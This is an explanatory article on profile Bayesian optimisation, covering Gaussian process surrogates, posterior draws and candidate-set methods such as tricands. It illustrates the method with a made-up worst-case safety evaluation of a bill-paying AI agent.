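# Profile Bayesian optimisation for finding worst-case failures in expensive AI evaluations

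## The problem and the surrogate model

Profile Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method for studying a system that is slow or costly to test. The user picks one input, and the method estimates, for each value of that input, the lowest result that any combination of the other inputs can produce. It typically uses tens or a few hundred real tests, and it chooses each new test using a fast statistical model fitted to the results so far. Kyger, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *Profile Bayesian Optimization for Expensive Computer Experiments* for a simulation of a jet-engine part.

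The parent field, Bayesian optimisation, is older and widely used. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces its roots to work by Kushner in 1964 and reports that Google's Vizier service, which relies on it, has tuned the parameters of more than 70 million problems. Bayesian optimisation usually suits problems with up to about 20 inputs and a few hundred tests, each taking minutes or hours (Frazier, 2018, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*).

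Testing an AI agent can pose the same problem. A long simulated task takes time and money, many conditions might affect the result, and the tester wants to know which of them make the agent fail. Nobody appears to have published a run of profile Bayesian optimisation on an AI system, so the case for using it there rests on how the method works, its record in engineering, and tests of related methods.

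### A payment agent

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. The numbers in this example are made up. The company chooses how many actions, from 1 to 50, the agent may take before it must stop and ask a person to confirm. This number is the *control setting*, written c, and it is the only input whose whole range the tester wants to scan.

Three other inputs also vary, but the company does not choose them. The agent's tools return errors at a rate between 0 and 30%, the conversation before the request can be up to 200 messages long, and the urgency of the request's wording ranges from 0 to 10. These inputs are the *nuisance conditions*, and u stands for all of them together.

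One run of the test means fixing c and u and giving the agent a batch of 50 simulated bills to pay. The tester adds up the money that went to the wrong place and divides by 50 to get an average loss per bill, L. If the company can tolerate a loss of $100 per bill, a natural *safety margin* is

g(c, u) = 1 − L/100.

The margin is 1 when no money goes astray, 0 when exactly $100 does, and negative when the agent fails. A *failing scenario* is a pair (c, u) that the tester has run and that gave a negative margin. For now, we assume that repeating a run gives the same margin. This is true of Kyger and colleagues' simulator, but usually not of a real AI agent.

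The quantity of interest is the *worst-case curve*,

W(c) = min over u of g(c, u),

which is the lowest margin that any nuisance conditions can produce at control setting c. If the tester could afford every run, finding it would be trivial. But even a coarse grid with 20 levels for each nuisance condition, repeated at all 50 control settings, comes to 400,000 runs. The number of runs that the tester can pay for, the *budget*, might be 60.

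### What the curve measures

Several other summaries of the same results are easy to confuse with W, and they can lead to different conclusions. The table shows constructed margins for four control settings under four sets of conditions. In A nothing is wrong, in B the tools fail 20% of the time, in C the conversation is long and the request is urgent, and D combines B and C. The average and the share failing treat the four sets of conditions as equally likely.

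| c | A | B | C | D | Average | Share failing | W(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.525 | 1/4 | −0.6 |
| 50 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.20 | 1/2 | −0.2 |

Someone who looked only at averages would choose c = 25, which has the highest average but also the worst failure in the table. This may be because the pause for confirmation at 25 can land halfway through a batch, and an agent already coping with errors and a long history might then pay part of the batch twice. Ranking the settings by probability of failure gives a different order again, with failure most likely at c = 50, although the losses there are smaller.

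The lowest value overall is −0.6. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation searches for this value, but a tester who found it still wouldn't know whether c = 10 or c = 50 is safe. The best guaranteed setting is the control setting with the least bad worst case. Here it is c = 10, where W(c) reaches its maximum of 0.4. Some methods search for this setting directly. That makes sense if the company will deploy one setting and cares about nothing else, but often it will also want to know how much less safe a looser setting would be, which requires the curve W(c).

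The worst conditions also change with the control setting. They are C at c = 1, D at c = 10 and c = 25, and B at c = 50, so the tester cannot find the worst u once and reuse it at every setting.

W is attractive because it can be calculated without probabilities. If conditions like D turn up in one session in a thousand, the average margin at c = 25 rises to about 0.9 and the probability of failure falls to 0.1%, while W(25) stays at −0.6. Ignoring how often the bad conditions occur seems right where an attacker can cause them, but too severe where they are a rare accident with small losses. W does depend heavily on the ranges that the tester allows. For example, raising the maximum tool error rate from 30% to 60% can only lower W or leave it unchanged.

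Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2017) use curves like W to study a coastal flooding model with five inputs in *Profile extrema for visualizing and quantifying uncertainties on excursion regions*. They explain that if the minimum at some setting is above a threshold, then the function is above that threshold at every input with that setting. With the threshold at zero, W(c) > 0 means that the agent passes under all the nuisance conditions in range. W(c) < 0 means that at least one set of conditions makes the agent fail, but it doesn't show how many do.

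Azzimonti and colleagues also show how much the choice of variable to scan matters. Their example is a function of two inputs that stays below a threshold on 87% of the input square. (They use curves of maxima because they are interested in high values.) Scanning the two inputs separately marks 44% of the square as clear, while scanning along two slanted directions, each a mixture of the inputs, marks 79%. If the payment agent's failures depended mainly on tool errors and hardly at all on the confirmation limit, W(c) would be negative nearly everywhere, and the company would learn little from it about which limit to choose.

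### Signs and names in the engineering papers

In Kyger and colleagues' application, the system is a diffuser, a duct that slows and cools the exhaust of an experimental jet engine before it reaches a turbine. The control setting is the diffuser's length. Short diffusers are cheaper and easier to fit into an engine, but they lose more energy. The nuisance conditions are four numbers that set the duct's curvature and one that sets where cold air enters. For each length, the engineers want to find the lowest energy loss they can get by varying the other five numbers. Kyger and colleagues call the curve of lowest loss against length the "profile optima" and write it T.

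Here the designer wants a low energy loss and will build the shape that achieves it, whereas in a safety test a low value is unwanted and the conditions that produce it are dangerous. Both problems involve finding the minimum over u at each c, so a program that solves one will solve the other without any change of sign.

A mistake has different consequences in the two problems, though. If the search misses the true minimum and reports a value that is too high, the diffuser's designer ends up with a slightly less efficient engine than was possible, while the tester of the payment agent may declare a setting safe when it is not.

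The two main papers on this problem use the word "nuisance" in opposite senses. Kyger and colleagues scan the control parameter and minimise over the nuisance parameters, as above. Their work builds on *Bayesian Adaptive Reconstruction of Profile Optima and Optimizers* (Ginsbourger, Baccou and colleagues, 2014), which optimises over "decision parameters" and describes the optimum as a function of the "nuisance variables", so the nuisance variables are the ones scanned. In that paper's terms, the confirmation limit would be the nuisance variable and the tool error rate a decision parameter.

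Kyger and colleagues use "profile" as statisticians do in "profile likelihood", which fixes the parameters of interest and maximises over the rest. *When do trajectories matter?* (2026), a paper on random transport processes, gives a typical example with three unknown parameters. The likelihood was already available on a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 points, so each profile took only a search along lines of stored numbers. A grid of 15,625 values is practical when each value is quick to compute, but the simplified diffuser simulation takes 10 minutes per run, so the same grid would take more than a hundred days.

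### A model built on similarity

When runs are this expensive, the tester needs a *surrogate*, a statistical model fitted to the runs made so far that predicts the results of runs not yet made. Fitting and using the surrogate must take much less time and compute than the runs themselves. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* that if an experiment takes 30 seconds, it makes little sense to spend several minutes training a neural network to stand in for it.

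The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that inputs close together tend to give similar outputs. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) treats this assumption as central to the subject. The model relies on it for every prediction about an untested input. If the agent passed comfortably with 10% tool errors, it will probably pass with 11%, but the same run is much weaker evidence about 30%.

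A function called the *kernel* turns "close" into a number. A common choice for a single input is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

which gives the correlation between the results at x and x′. The constant ℓ is the *length scale*, and it sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. At a distance of one length scale the correlation is 0.61, at two it is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01, which is next to nothing. With several inputs, each can have a length scale of its own, so that a small change in tool error rate can matter as much as a large change in conversation length.

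It may help to think of a Gaussian process as a large collection of possible curves. Before any runs, the collection contains every curve that varies at about the rate the length scale implies. Each run then removes the curves that do not pass through the observed result. The average of the surviving curves is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty. Formally, the model assumes that the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and this makes both quantities easy to compute. Let m and σ² be the mean and variance assumed before any runs, y the list of observed results, K the table of correlations between the tested inputs, and k(x) the list of correlations between a new input x and each tested one. Then

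posterior mean: μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

posterior variance: s²(x) = σ² [1 − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)].

"Posterior" means after taking the runs into account. The mean starts at m and moves towards the results of nearby runs, in proportion to their correlation with x. The factor K⁻¹ prevents double counting, since two runs at nearly the same input give little more information than one. The variance starts at σ² and shrinks near tested inputs. Under the model, the true value lies within 1.96 s(x) of μ(x) with 95% probability.

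### Three runs

Suppose the tester keeps the payment agent in conditions D and varies only c. Three runs, at c = 10, 25 and 50, have given the margins in the table: 0.4, −0.6 and −0.1. With ℓ = 10, m = 0 and σ = 0.5, the formulas give these predictions at four untested settings.

| c | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.31 to 1.11 |
| 17 | −0.07 | 0.19 | −0.43 to 0.29 |
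| 30 | −0.64 | 0.22 | −1.06 to −0.21 |
| 38 | −0.37 | 0.38 | −1.11 to 0.38 |

At the three tested settings the interval has no width, because the model passes exactly through the data. Between them it widens and then narrows. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of Gramacy's textbook *Surrogates* (2020), compares the shape to a string of sausages. The prediction at c = 30 is lower than any result so far, because the margin was falling steeply as c approached 25 and a smooth curve cannot reverse direction immediately. At c = 1 the interval extends above 1, although the margin cannot. This happens because the normal distribution has no upper limit and the formulas do not include the margin's limit.

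Far from all the data, the prediction returns to m and the variance to σ². Kyger and colleagues rescale their results to have a mean of zero before fitting, which is equivalent to setting m to the average of the runs so far. In a safety test where most runs have passed, the predicted mean will therefore be a pass in any region far from the tested points, and only the wide interval there shows that the region is untested.

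The observed results y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. As *Gaussian Process Regression* notes, how much uncertainty a run removes depends on its location, not its result. If the run at c = 25 had returned +0.6, the standard deviation at c = 30 would still be 0.22. A surprising result therefore doesn't widen the intervals around it when ℓ and σ are held fixed.

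The predictions depend strongly on the length scale ℓ. If ℓ changes from 10 to 3 with the same three runs, the interval at c = 30 becomes −1.10 to 0.80, and a failure that looked near-certain becomes uncertain. The scale σ has less effect. As *Bayesian Optimization for Inhomogeneous Functions via Locally Adaptive Kernels* (2026) points out, it changes the width of the intervals but not the posterior mean.

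Testers rarely know ℓ in advance, so they estimate it from the runs. Frazier describes three standard ways to do this. Testers can choose the value that makes the observed results most probable, add a prior that steers the estimate away from unreasonable values, or average the predictions over many plausible values. The last two are safer when data are scarce. Three runs provide almost no information about ℓ, and even 20 runs spread over four inputs may not provide much.

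The kernel also determines how smooth the curves are. The kernel above assumes extremely smooth curves, and Rasmussen and Williams report that Stein argues this is unrealistic for many physical processes. Stein's alternative, the Matérn family of kernels, allows rougher curves, and Kyger and colleagues use it.

Both kinds of kernel use the same length scale over the whole input range, so no single ℓ fits well if the agent's behaviour changes slowly over most of the range and abruptly in one part of it. Kyger and colleagues had this problem with the diffuser, because of its combustion dynamics, and used a *deep* Gaussian process, which first stretches and squeezes the input space so that one length scale is enough.

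None of this helps with a failure that lies in a very small pocket. Runs just outside the pocket give ordinary results, so the surrogate model gets no evidence that the failure is there. The usefulness of this approach therefore depends largely on whether AI systems fail in broad regions or in small pockets.

### Fit, choose, run, refit

The surrogate is useful because it guides the choice of runs. Frazier describes the usual procedure, which begins with a batch of runs spread over the whole input space. Kyger and colleagues spread theirs with a Latin hypercube, a design that cuts the range of each input into as many equal slices as there are runs and puts exactly one run in each slice. The program then fits the surrogate to all the results so far, scores possible next runs with a formula called the *acquisition rule*, and picks the one with the highest score. The tester makes that run, the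 program adds the result to the data, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Kyger and colleagues start with 5 runs per input for simple functions and 10 for complicated ones, and stop when the total reaches three times the starting number. The payment agent has four inputs, so this rule would mean 20 starting runs out of 60 if its function is simple, or 40 out of 120 if it is complicated. For the diffuser, which has six inputs, they used 50 starting runs out of 150. At 10 minutes each, the 150 runs add up to about 25 hours of simulation.

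In the three-run example, the predicted margin is lowest at c = 30, so a run there would probably reveal another failure, perhaps a worse one. At c = 38 the predicted margin is higher, but the uncertainty is much greater and the lower end of the interval is slightly lower than at c = 30. Choosing c = 30 is called exploitation, and choosing c = 38 is called exploration. The acquisition rule balances the two, and the most common rule, expected improvement, combines them in a single score.

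Suppose the tester runs the agent at c = 38 and gets 0.2, a pass. Refitting the model with ℓ and σ unchanged moves the prediction at c = 30 from −0.64 to −0.36 and halves its standard deviation to 0.11. The model now predicts a milder failure at c = 30, with less uncertainty, even though the agent has never run there.

Profile Bayesian optimisation uses the same loop with a different goal. The ordinary version returns the single best input it has found, so on the payment agent it would tend to concentrate its runs around c = 25 in conditions D. The profile version must estimate W at every control setting, so it also has to use runs on settings where the worst case is not especially bad. At each c, it searches over u using a finite list of candidate inputs, some of which it places in the gaps between tested points.

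The loop can correct many of the surrogate's errors, because a wrong prediction is soon exposed if it leads the loop to test that point. Errors that lead the loop to avoid a region are more dangerous. If the estimated length scale is too long, a few passing results produce narrow intervals across a wide region. The acquisition rule then gives that region low scores, and the loop may never do the run that would have revealed the mistake.

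## Estimating the worst-case curve from candidate points

The surrogate predicts the margin at any single input, but W(c) is a minimum over all the nuisance conditions. To estimate it, Ginsbourger and colleagues simulate complete functions from the fitted Gaussian process and find the minimum of each one at each control setting. Kyger and colleagues do the same, and Azzimonti and colleagues do something similar for their flooding model with a few hundred approximate simulations. Reporting the lowest predicted mean at each control setting would be simpler, but it gives no measure of uncertainty, and the resulting curve tends to be too high.

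### A thousand possible curves

A Gaussian process is like a large collection of possible functions that all pass through the observed results, and a *posterior draw* picks one of them at random. A computer can't store the function's value at every input, so the program records it only at a finite list of inputs, the *candidate set*. For the payment agent, each candidate is a pair (c, u), and the set needs many different values of u at every c.

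The estimate that Kyger and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Draw one function from the surrogate and record its value at every candidate.
2. At each control setting, keep the lowest of these values. Together they form one possible worst-case curve.
3. Repeat until there are 1,000 such curves.
4. At each control setting, report the mean of the 1,000 lowest values, and the two values that cut off the bottom 2.5% and the top 2.5%.

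The mean is the estimate of W(c), and the two cut-offs are the ends of a 95% interval. The table shows four draws, using made-up values, for three candidates at one control setting.

| Draw | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

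The estimate is 0.00, whereas reporting the lowest mean would have given 0.20 and made the worst case look safer. The lowest value is negative in two of the four draws, so the probability under the surrogate that at least one of these candidates fails is about one half. A tester may care more about that probability than about the mean, and can compute it from the same draws.

The number of draws mainly affects the interval. With 1,000 draws, 25 values lie beyond each end, but with 200 only five do, so the ends become unreliable. On a test function with two inputs, Kyger and colleagues found that increasing the number of draws from 200 to 1,000 cut the average width of the final intervals from 2.26 to 1.26. Increasing it to 5,000 cut the width only to 1.16, and the whole procedure still took little more than a minute.

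### Joint draws and their cost

Step 1 must draw the values at all the candidates together, because margins under similar conditions rise and fall together. For two candidates x and x′, the surrogate's remaining uncertainty has covariance

s(x, x′) = σ² [k(x, x′) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x′)],

which is the earlier formula for the posterior variance when x = x′. The program puts these covariances into a table S with one row and one column per candidate. It then finds a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = S, and computes each draw as μ + Lz, where μ is the list of predicted means and z is a list of independent standard normal numbers.

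The values at two untested candidates that differ by one percentage point of tool errors might have a correlation of 0.99. In standard deviations from the mean, these values are z₁ and 0.99z₁ + 0.14z₂, so they are nearly equal in every draw. The lower of the two is on average 0.06 standard deviations below the mean. If the program drew them independently, it would be 0.56 below, and a tester could keep lowering the estimate of W(c) by adding near-copies of the same candidate, without learning anything about the agent.

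The slowest step is finding L, which takes about N³/3 arithmetic operations for N candidates, so doubling the candidates multiplies the work by eight. Kyger and colleagues were able to use a grid of 10,000 candidates for a demonstration with two inputs. For the diffuser, a set of 25,000 would need about 16 times as much work after every new run, and the table S would have 625 million entries.

The *Vecchia approximation* avoids this. The program draws the values one at a time, basing each new value on at most 40 others instead of all of them, so the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to N.

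The mean and interval at one control setting depend only on how the candidates at that setting vary together. With exact draws, 50 separate sets of 500 candidates would therefore give the same answers as one set of 25,000, apart from sampling noise, and finding L would take one 2,500th of the computation. Kyger and colleagues instead draw jointly over the whole input space, which they consider essential because results also vary smoothly with c. The full joint draw becomes necessary for questions about several settings at once, such as the probability that W stays positive everywhere from c = 5 to c = 15.

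### Errors in both directions

The estimate can be too high because the candidate set misses the worst conditions. Suppose that at one control setting the margin depends only on the tool error rate u, in percent, as

g(u) = 0.9 − 1.5 exp(−(u − 20)²/8).

The agent passes easily at most error rates but has a margin of −0.6 at 20%. If the candidates are at 2.5%, 7.5% and so on in steps of 5 percentage points, the nearest ones are at 17.5% and 22.5%, where the margin is 0.21. Even a perfect surrogate would then give W = 0.21, a pass. The interval only covers uncertainty about the candidates, so it can be narrow and entirely above zero even though the agent fails between two of them.

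Uncertainty pushes the estimate the other way. In every draw, the lowest value is no higher than the value at any particular candidate. Averaging over the draws, the mean of the minima is no higher than the mean at any candidate, and so no higher than the lowest of the means. The size of the gap depends on how many candidates are uncertain and how independent they are. For n independent standard normal values, the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the expected minimum as

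n ∫ x (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. This comes to −0.56 for 2 values, −1.54 for 10 and −2.51 for 100.

Suppose the payment agent has ten untested candidates at some control setting, far enough apart to be nearly independent, each with a predicted mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimate of W is 0.5 − 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.04. With 100 such candidates it is −0.25, so the surrogate predicts a failure at that setting even though it predicts a pass for each candidate.

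If the surrogate's uncertainty is accurate, the mean of the minima is the correct forecast of the lowest margin among the candidates, and the lowest mean is too optimistic. With 100 conditions that could each go badly, at least one probably will. Early in a search, however, the surrogate's uncertainty may be badly wrong, and then the mean of the minima mostly reflects the number of untested candidates.

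For a safety test, missed conditions are the more serious problem. A tester can rule out a false alarm with a few runs at the suspicious conditions, but a false pass gives them no reason to check. They also can't easily judge a candidate set from the estimate it produces, because the two errors can cancel. They can test the set by repeating the final estimate with a denser one, which needs no new runs of the agent. If the estimate falls sharply, the original set was probably too sparse, though only a real run can show whether the new low point is a failure.

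### Grids and random candidates

The simplest candidate set is a grid. For two inputs, 50 values of each make 2,500 points, which Kyger and colleagues report as the size used in the 2014 paper. The same spacing needs 6.25 million points for the payment agent's four inputs and 50⁶ (more than 15 billion) for the diffuser's six, which is too many for joint draws to be feasible.

A Latin hypercube, the design described above for the starting runs, can have any number of points. It covers the range of each input evenly, but with many inputs it leaves most of the combined space empty. *Voronoi Candidates for Bayesian Optimization* (Wycoff, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ten inputs, where cutting each range in half divides the space into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 blocks. With 1,000 candidates, the block that contains the minimum gets about one on average. The payment agent's three nuisance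 conditions give only eight blocks, and 300 candidates would put about 37 in each, so random candidates cover the space better here.

Neither kind of set depends on the runs already made, so some candidates will fall right beside a tested point, where the surrogate's uncertainty is already small. Some large gaps between tested points will contain no candidates.

### Tricands

*Triangulation candidates for Bayesian optimization* (Gramacy, Sauer and Wycoff, 2021) places candidates, called *tricands*, in the gaps between tested points. The surrogate's uncertainty grows with distance from the data, so a posterior draw is likely to have its lowest value in one of these gaps. With one input, there is a candidate halfway between each pair of neighbouring tested points and one between each outermost tested point and the edge of the input range.

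With two inputs, the program first joins the tested points into triangles. It uses the *Delaunay triangulation*, in which the circle through the corners of any triangle has no other tested point inside it. This avoids long, thin triangles where possible. With three inputs the pieces are tetrahedra, and with d inputs each piece has d + 1 corners. The program puts an interior candidate at the barycentre of each piece, which is the average of its corners:

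x̃ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_{d+1}) / (d + 1).

A triangle with corners (0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.8) has a candidate at (0.5, 0.4). This is close to the point where the surrogate is least certain, though probably not exactly there, and finding it takes almost no computation.

Interior candidates all lie inside the *convex hull*, the outline that a rubber band would make around the tested points. The worst conditions may well lie outside it, so tricands also include an edge candidate for each side, or *facet*, of the hull. Starting at the midpoint m of the facet, the program moves outwards at right angles and stops before it reaches the edge of the input range:

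edge candidate = m + λav.

Here v is the outward unit vector, a is the distance from m to the first wall along v, and λ is a fraction the user chooses. Gramacy and colleagues use λ = 0.5, and Kyger and colleagues use 0.9.

For example, suppose both inputs range from 0 to 1 and the top facet of the hull connects the runs at (0.3, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.8). Its midpoint is (0.5, 0.8), the outward direction is straight up, and the wall is 0.2 away. The halfway rule puts the candidate at a height of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90, and the 90% rule puts it at 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.98.

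In two dimensions, n tested points with h of them on the hull give 2n − 2 − h triangles. For example, ten points with six on the hull give 12 interior candidates and 6 edge candidates. As runs accumulate in one area, the triangles there shrink, so candidates become denser where the search has found something interesting.

Profile Bayesian optimisation needs an estimate at every control setting, but tricands leave parts of the control range empty, so it can't use them for all the inputs. Kyger and colleagues therefore drop the control setting c from the tested points, triangulate the points in the space of nuisance conditions, and copy the resulting candidates to each of 50 values of c. During the search they choose new values of c each round, spread over the whole range. For the final estimate they use an even grid.

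For problems with more inputs, they keep a random selection of at most 100(d − 1) nuisance candidates. This limit is 300 for the payment agent, so 50 control settings give up to 15,000 candidates, compared with 6.25 million for the grid. For the diffuser, the limit is 500, which gives up to 25,000 candidates. Gramacy and colleagues find that 100 points in six dimensions produce about 10,000 tricands, so the diffuser search probably ignores most of the gaps in any one round.

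Tricands also leave out the tested conditions, since every candidate lies between or beyond them. If the payment agent has failed badly in conditions D at c = 25, the tester will want to know how it performs in D at c = 26 and c = 50, but the program only examines conditions near D. Adding every tested u to the list would fix this, and after 60 runs it would add at most 60 nuisance candidates, which seems acceptable.

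### How well tricands work

Gramacy and colleagues compared tricands with Latin hypercube candidates and with a gradient search, which climbs the acquisition rule's score from several starting points. They repeated each test from 100 random starts. The goal in every test was to find the single lowest value of a function, so the results are evidence about the quality of the candidates but not direct evidence about how well they help estimate a whole curve.

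On the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test with two inputs, tricands with expected improvement found lower values than gradient search in the median trial at every number of runs. Tricands used about 1,700 evaluations of the acquisition rule, and gradient search used about 9,000. This saving is minor when each run of an AI agent takes several minutes, because the acquisition rule is a formula that is quick to evaluate. It matters more in the profile method, where the score depends on posterior draws and gradient search is impractical.

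A more realistic test used a simulator of a manufacturer that stocks eight parts. The inputs are the eight target stock levels and the output is profit, which varies randomly from run to run, as an AI agent's results usually do. Tricands improved more slowly than gradient search at first but finished ahead by a small, statistically significant margin (p = 0.0037). A hybrid that started a gradient search from the best tricand did best, beating plain tricands in 85 of the 100 trials and plain gradient search in 88.

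The test most like a search for failures used a function of two inputs that is mostly flat except in one quadrant. Only about a tenth of the input space leads a search towards the minimum. With 20 candidates per step, tricands did better than Latin hypercube candidates in the median trial throughout the search. When a gradient search followed the candidates, the tricands version found the lowest value in 97 of the 100 trials.

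This is encouraging, but a region covering a tenth of the space is fairly easy to hit by chance. Each search began with 12 random runs, which would all miss such a region only 28% of the time (0.9¹²), so most searches would have started with at least one run inside it. If the region covered a thousandth of the space, all 12 runs would miss it about 99% of the time.

Gramacy and colleagues also noticed that better results in 90 of 100 trials may have come with worse results in the other ten. This may have been bad luck, or it may be because tricands leave so little to chance, in which case adding some random candidates would help. A tester with a single budget gets only one trial, so a mix of tricands and random candidates is probably safer. Later comparisons by Kyger and colleagues don't settle this, because every method they compared used tricands in some form.

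### Runs at the edge

Kyger and colleagues chose the 90% rule because they often find minima near the edge of the input range. Safety tests seem likely to have minima there too. If tool errors, long conversations and urgent wording each make the payment agent perform worse, the lowest margin is in the corner where all three are at their maximum.

Edge candidates do not always get close to a corner. Suppose each nuisance condition is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the margin at some control setting is 0.9 − 0.5(u₁ + u₂ + u₃), which is −0.6 in the worst corner. An edge candidate that starts at (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) and moves toward the wall u₁ = 1 stops at (0.98, 0.5, 0.5), where the margin is only −0.09. If the hull happens to have a facet that squarely faces the corner, with its midpoint at (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), the candidate stops at (0.98, 0.98, 0.98), where the margin is −0.57. Kyger and colleagues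 acknowledge that their candidates could be slow to find a minimum in a corner.

Gramacy and colleagues considered making real runs at every corner but decided against it because eight inputs have 256 corners, which would use nearly the whole budget of their largest test. Adding the corners to the candidate set takes far fewer runs, because a corner is run only if the acquisition rule picks it. The payment agent's nuisance conditions have eight corners and the diffuser's have 32.

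Much of the literature is about the opposite problem, that searches waste runs at the edge. *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a tendency of most acquisition rules. A point at the edge has tested points on only one side, so the surrogate's predictions are less certain there, and a rule that rewards uncertainty favours it. *BOCK* (Oh, Gavves and Welling, 2018) links the problem to the number of inputs. With three inputs, 27% of the space lies within 5% of an edge, and with ten inputs 65% does. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (Binois and Wycoff, 2021) describes it as hopeless to test every face and corner before searching the interior.

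Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, measured how many runs it took to find the best point on a grid of 1,331 points with three inputs, using a surrogate with exactly the right kernel. Starting from a single random run, expected improvement tended to visit the far corners first and needed 94 runs on average. The total fell to 76 with 16 initial random runs, but rose to 81 with 35. They argue that when the length scale is short, a run in a corner gives information only about that corner.

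Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, dispute part of this account. They consider a surrogate so uninformed that its tested points are uncorrelated. If the best result so far is b standard deviations better than the surrogate's prior mean, they prove that expected improvement picks a next run whose correlation ρ with the best run satisfies

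ρ √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ b.

For b = 1 this gives a correlation of at least 0.54. With the earlier kernel, the next run is then within about 1.1 length scales of the best one, rather than in a distant corner. The proof requires the best result so far to be better than the prior mean. A search that starts from one random run often has no such result yet, which may be why Cheon and colleagues saw such searches go to the corners. Hvarfner and colleagues agree that a search can still choose runs at the edge when the estimated length scale of some input is very long, because the surrogate then treats that input as irrelevant.

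The choice of surrogate also affects which points are chosen. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan et al., 2025) proves that if the surrogate can only represent linear functions, common acquisition rules always choose a point on the edge of the search space. The paper avoids this by mapping the inputs onto a sphere, which has no edge.

Siivola and colleagues propose a different remedy. Whenever the acquisition rule picks a point within 1% of the edge, the program skips the run and adds to the surrogate the assumption that the function gets worse toward that edge. This helped when the function's minimum was in the interior, but did slightly worse than the ordinary method when the minimum was on the edge.

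That remedy makes sense for tuning software, where engineers set wide ranges and expect the best setting to be inside them. In a safety test, the edge usually represents the harshest conditions that the tester considers realistic, so skipping those runs would be a bad idea. The wasted runs are those at the extremes of a condition that has no effect on the agent. Spreading the starting runs well seems to be a better protection against this waste. Cheon and colleagues found that Latin hypercube starts saved one or two runs compared with random ones on a function with four inputs, although the best number of starting runs there was only about three.

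The value of λ also affects how quickly the search reaches the edge. With one nuisance input and an outermost run at 0.8, the halfway rule allows runs at 0.90, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, so the search takes five runs to get within 0.01 of the edge. With the 90% rule, it takes two runs, at 0.98 and 0.998. The gap between 0.8 and 0.98 then gets its own interior candidate.

### More inputs

Tricands become impractical at around ten inputs, because the number of pieces in a triangulation of n points in d dimensions can grow as fast as n^⌈d/2⌉. Wycoff and colleagues report that generating 2,000 candidates from 100 points in ten dimensions took more than two minutes, and that they could not complete 100 runs on a problem with 12 inputs.

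The candidates also cluster towards the middle, because each is an average of d + 1 points and averages vary less than the points themselves. If the corners of a piece are roughly independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, each has a standard deviation of 0.29 on any one input. In ten dimensions, the average of 11 corners has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so nearly all the interior candidates are between 0.3 and 0.7 on any given input.

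Wycoff and colleagues replace the triangulation with *Voronoi candidates*, which are points equally far from two or more tested points. To make one, the program picks a tested point and searches outward from it in a chosen direction. At each step it checks which tested point is nearest, moving further out if that is still the starting point and back otherwise. Each step halves the search interval, so the program quickly finds where the starting point and another tested point are equally near. Generating a set of candidates for 2,000 tested points in 100 dimensions takes seconds.

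If the path reaches the edge of the search space before it enters the region closest to another point, the program goes only halfway to the edge. Voronoi candidates found better values than gradient search on seven of eight problems with 10 to 60 inputs, and took less time on all eight.

The exception was a simulated lunar landing with 12 inputs, in which setting the eleventh input very close to 1 gives a good score whatever the others are. Latin hypercube candidates found this quickly, and Wycoff and colleagues suspect that the halfway rule made their own method perform worse. Similarly, one extreme condition could easily be enough to make an AI agent fail. Kyger and colleagues suggest Voronoi candidates for problems too large for tricands, but a tester who uses them should probably add some candidates at the extremes of each input. All of these ways of generating candidates require numerical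 inputs, so conditions expressed as text must first be converted to numbers.

### Surfaces that change character

The estimate of W is only as good as the functions drawn from the surrogate. If an agent behaves steadily until the conversation exceeds its memory and then fails abruptly, the surrogate needs to be something like the *deep Gaussian process* that Kyger and colleagues fitted to the diffuser. In their version, an extra layer maps the original inputs to d new coordinates, each a Gaussian process, and an ordinary Gaussian process then predicts the result from these coordinates.

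The program infers this layer from the same few runs by random sampling, using 10,000 steps for the first fit and 2,000 after each new run. It discards the first half of the steps, keeps 100 plausible versions of the layer, and takes ten posterior draws from each to make up the usual 1,000. On a function with four inputs, a search that added 80 runs took about four and a half hours, or more than three minutes per added run. Using 200 draws cut the total to 35 minutes, but the typical error of the estimated curve rose from 0.08 to 0.26. The longer computation is acceptable when each real run takes ten minutes or more. The extra flexibility does not guarantee accurate uncertainty estimates, since the intervals on this function were often too narrow.

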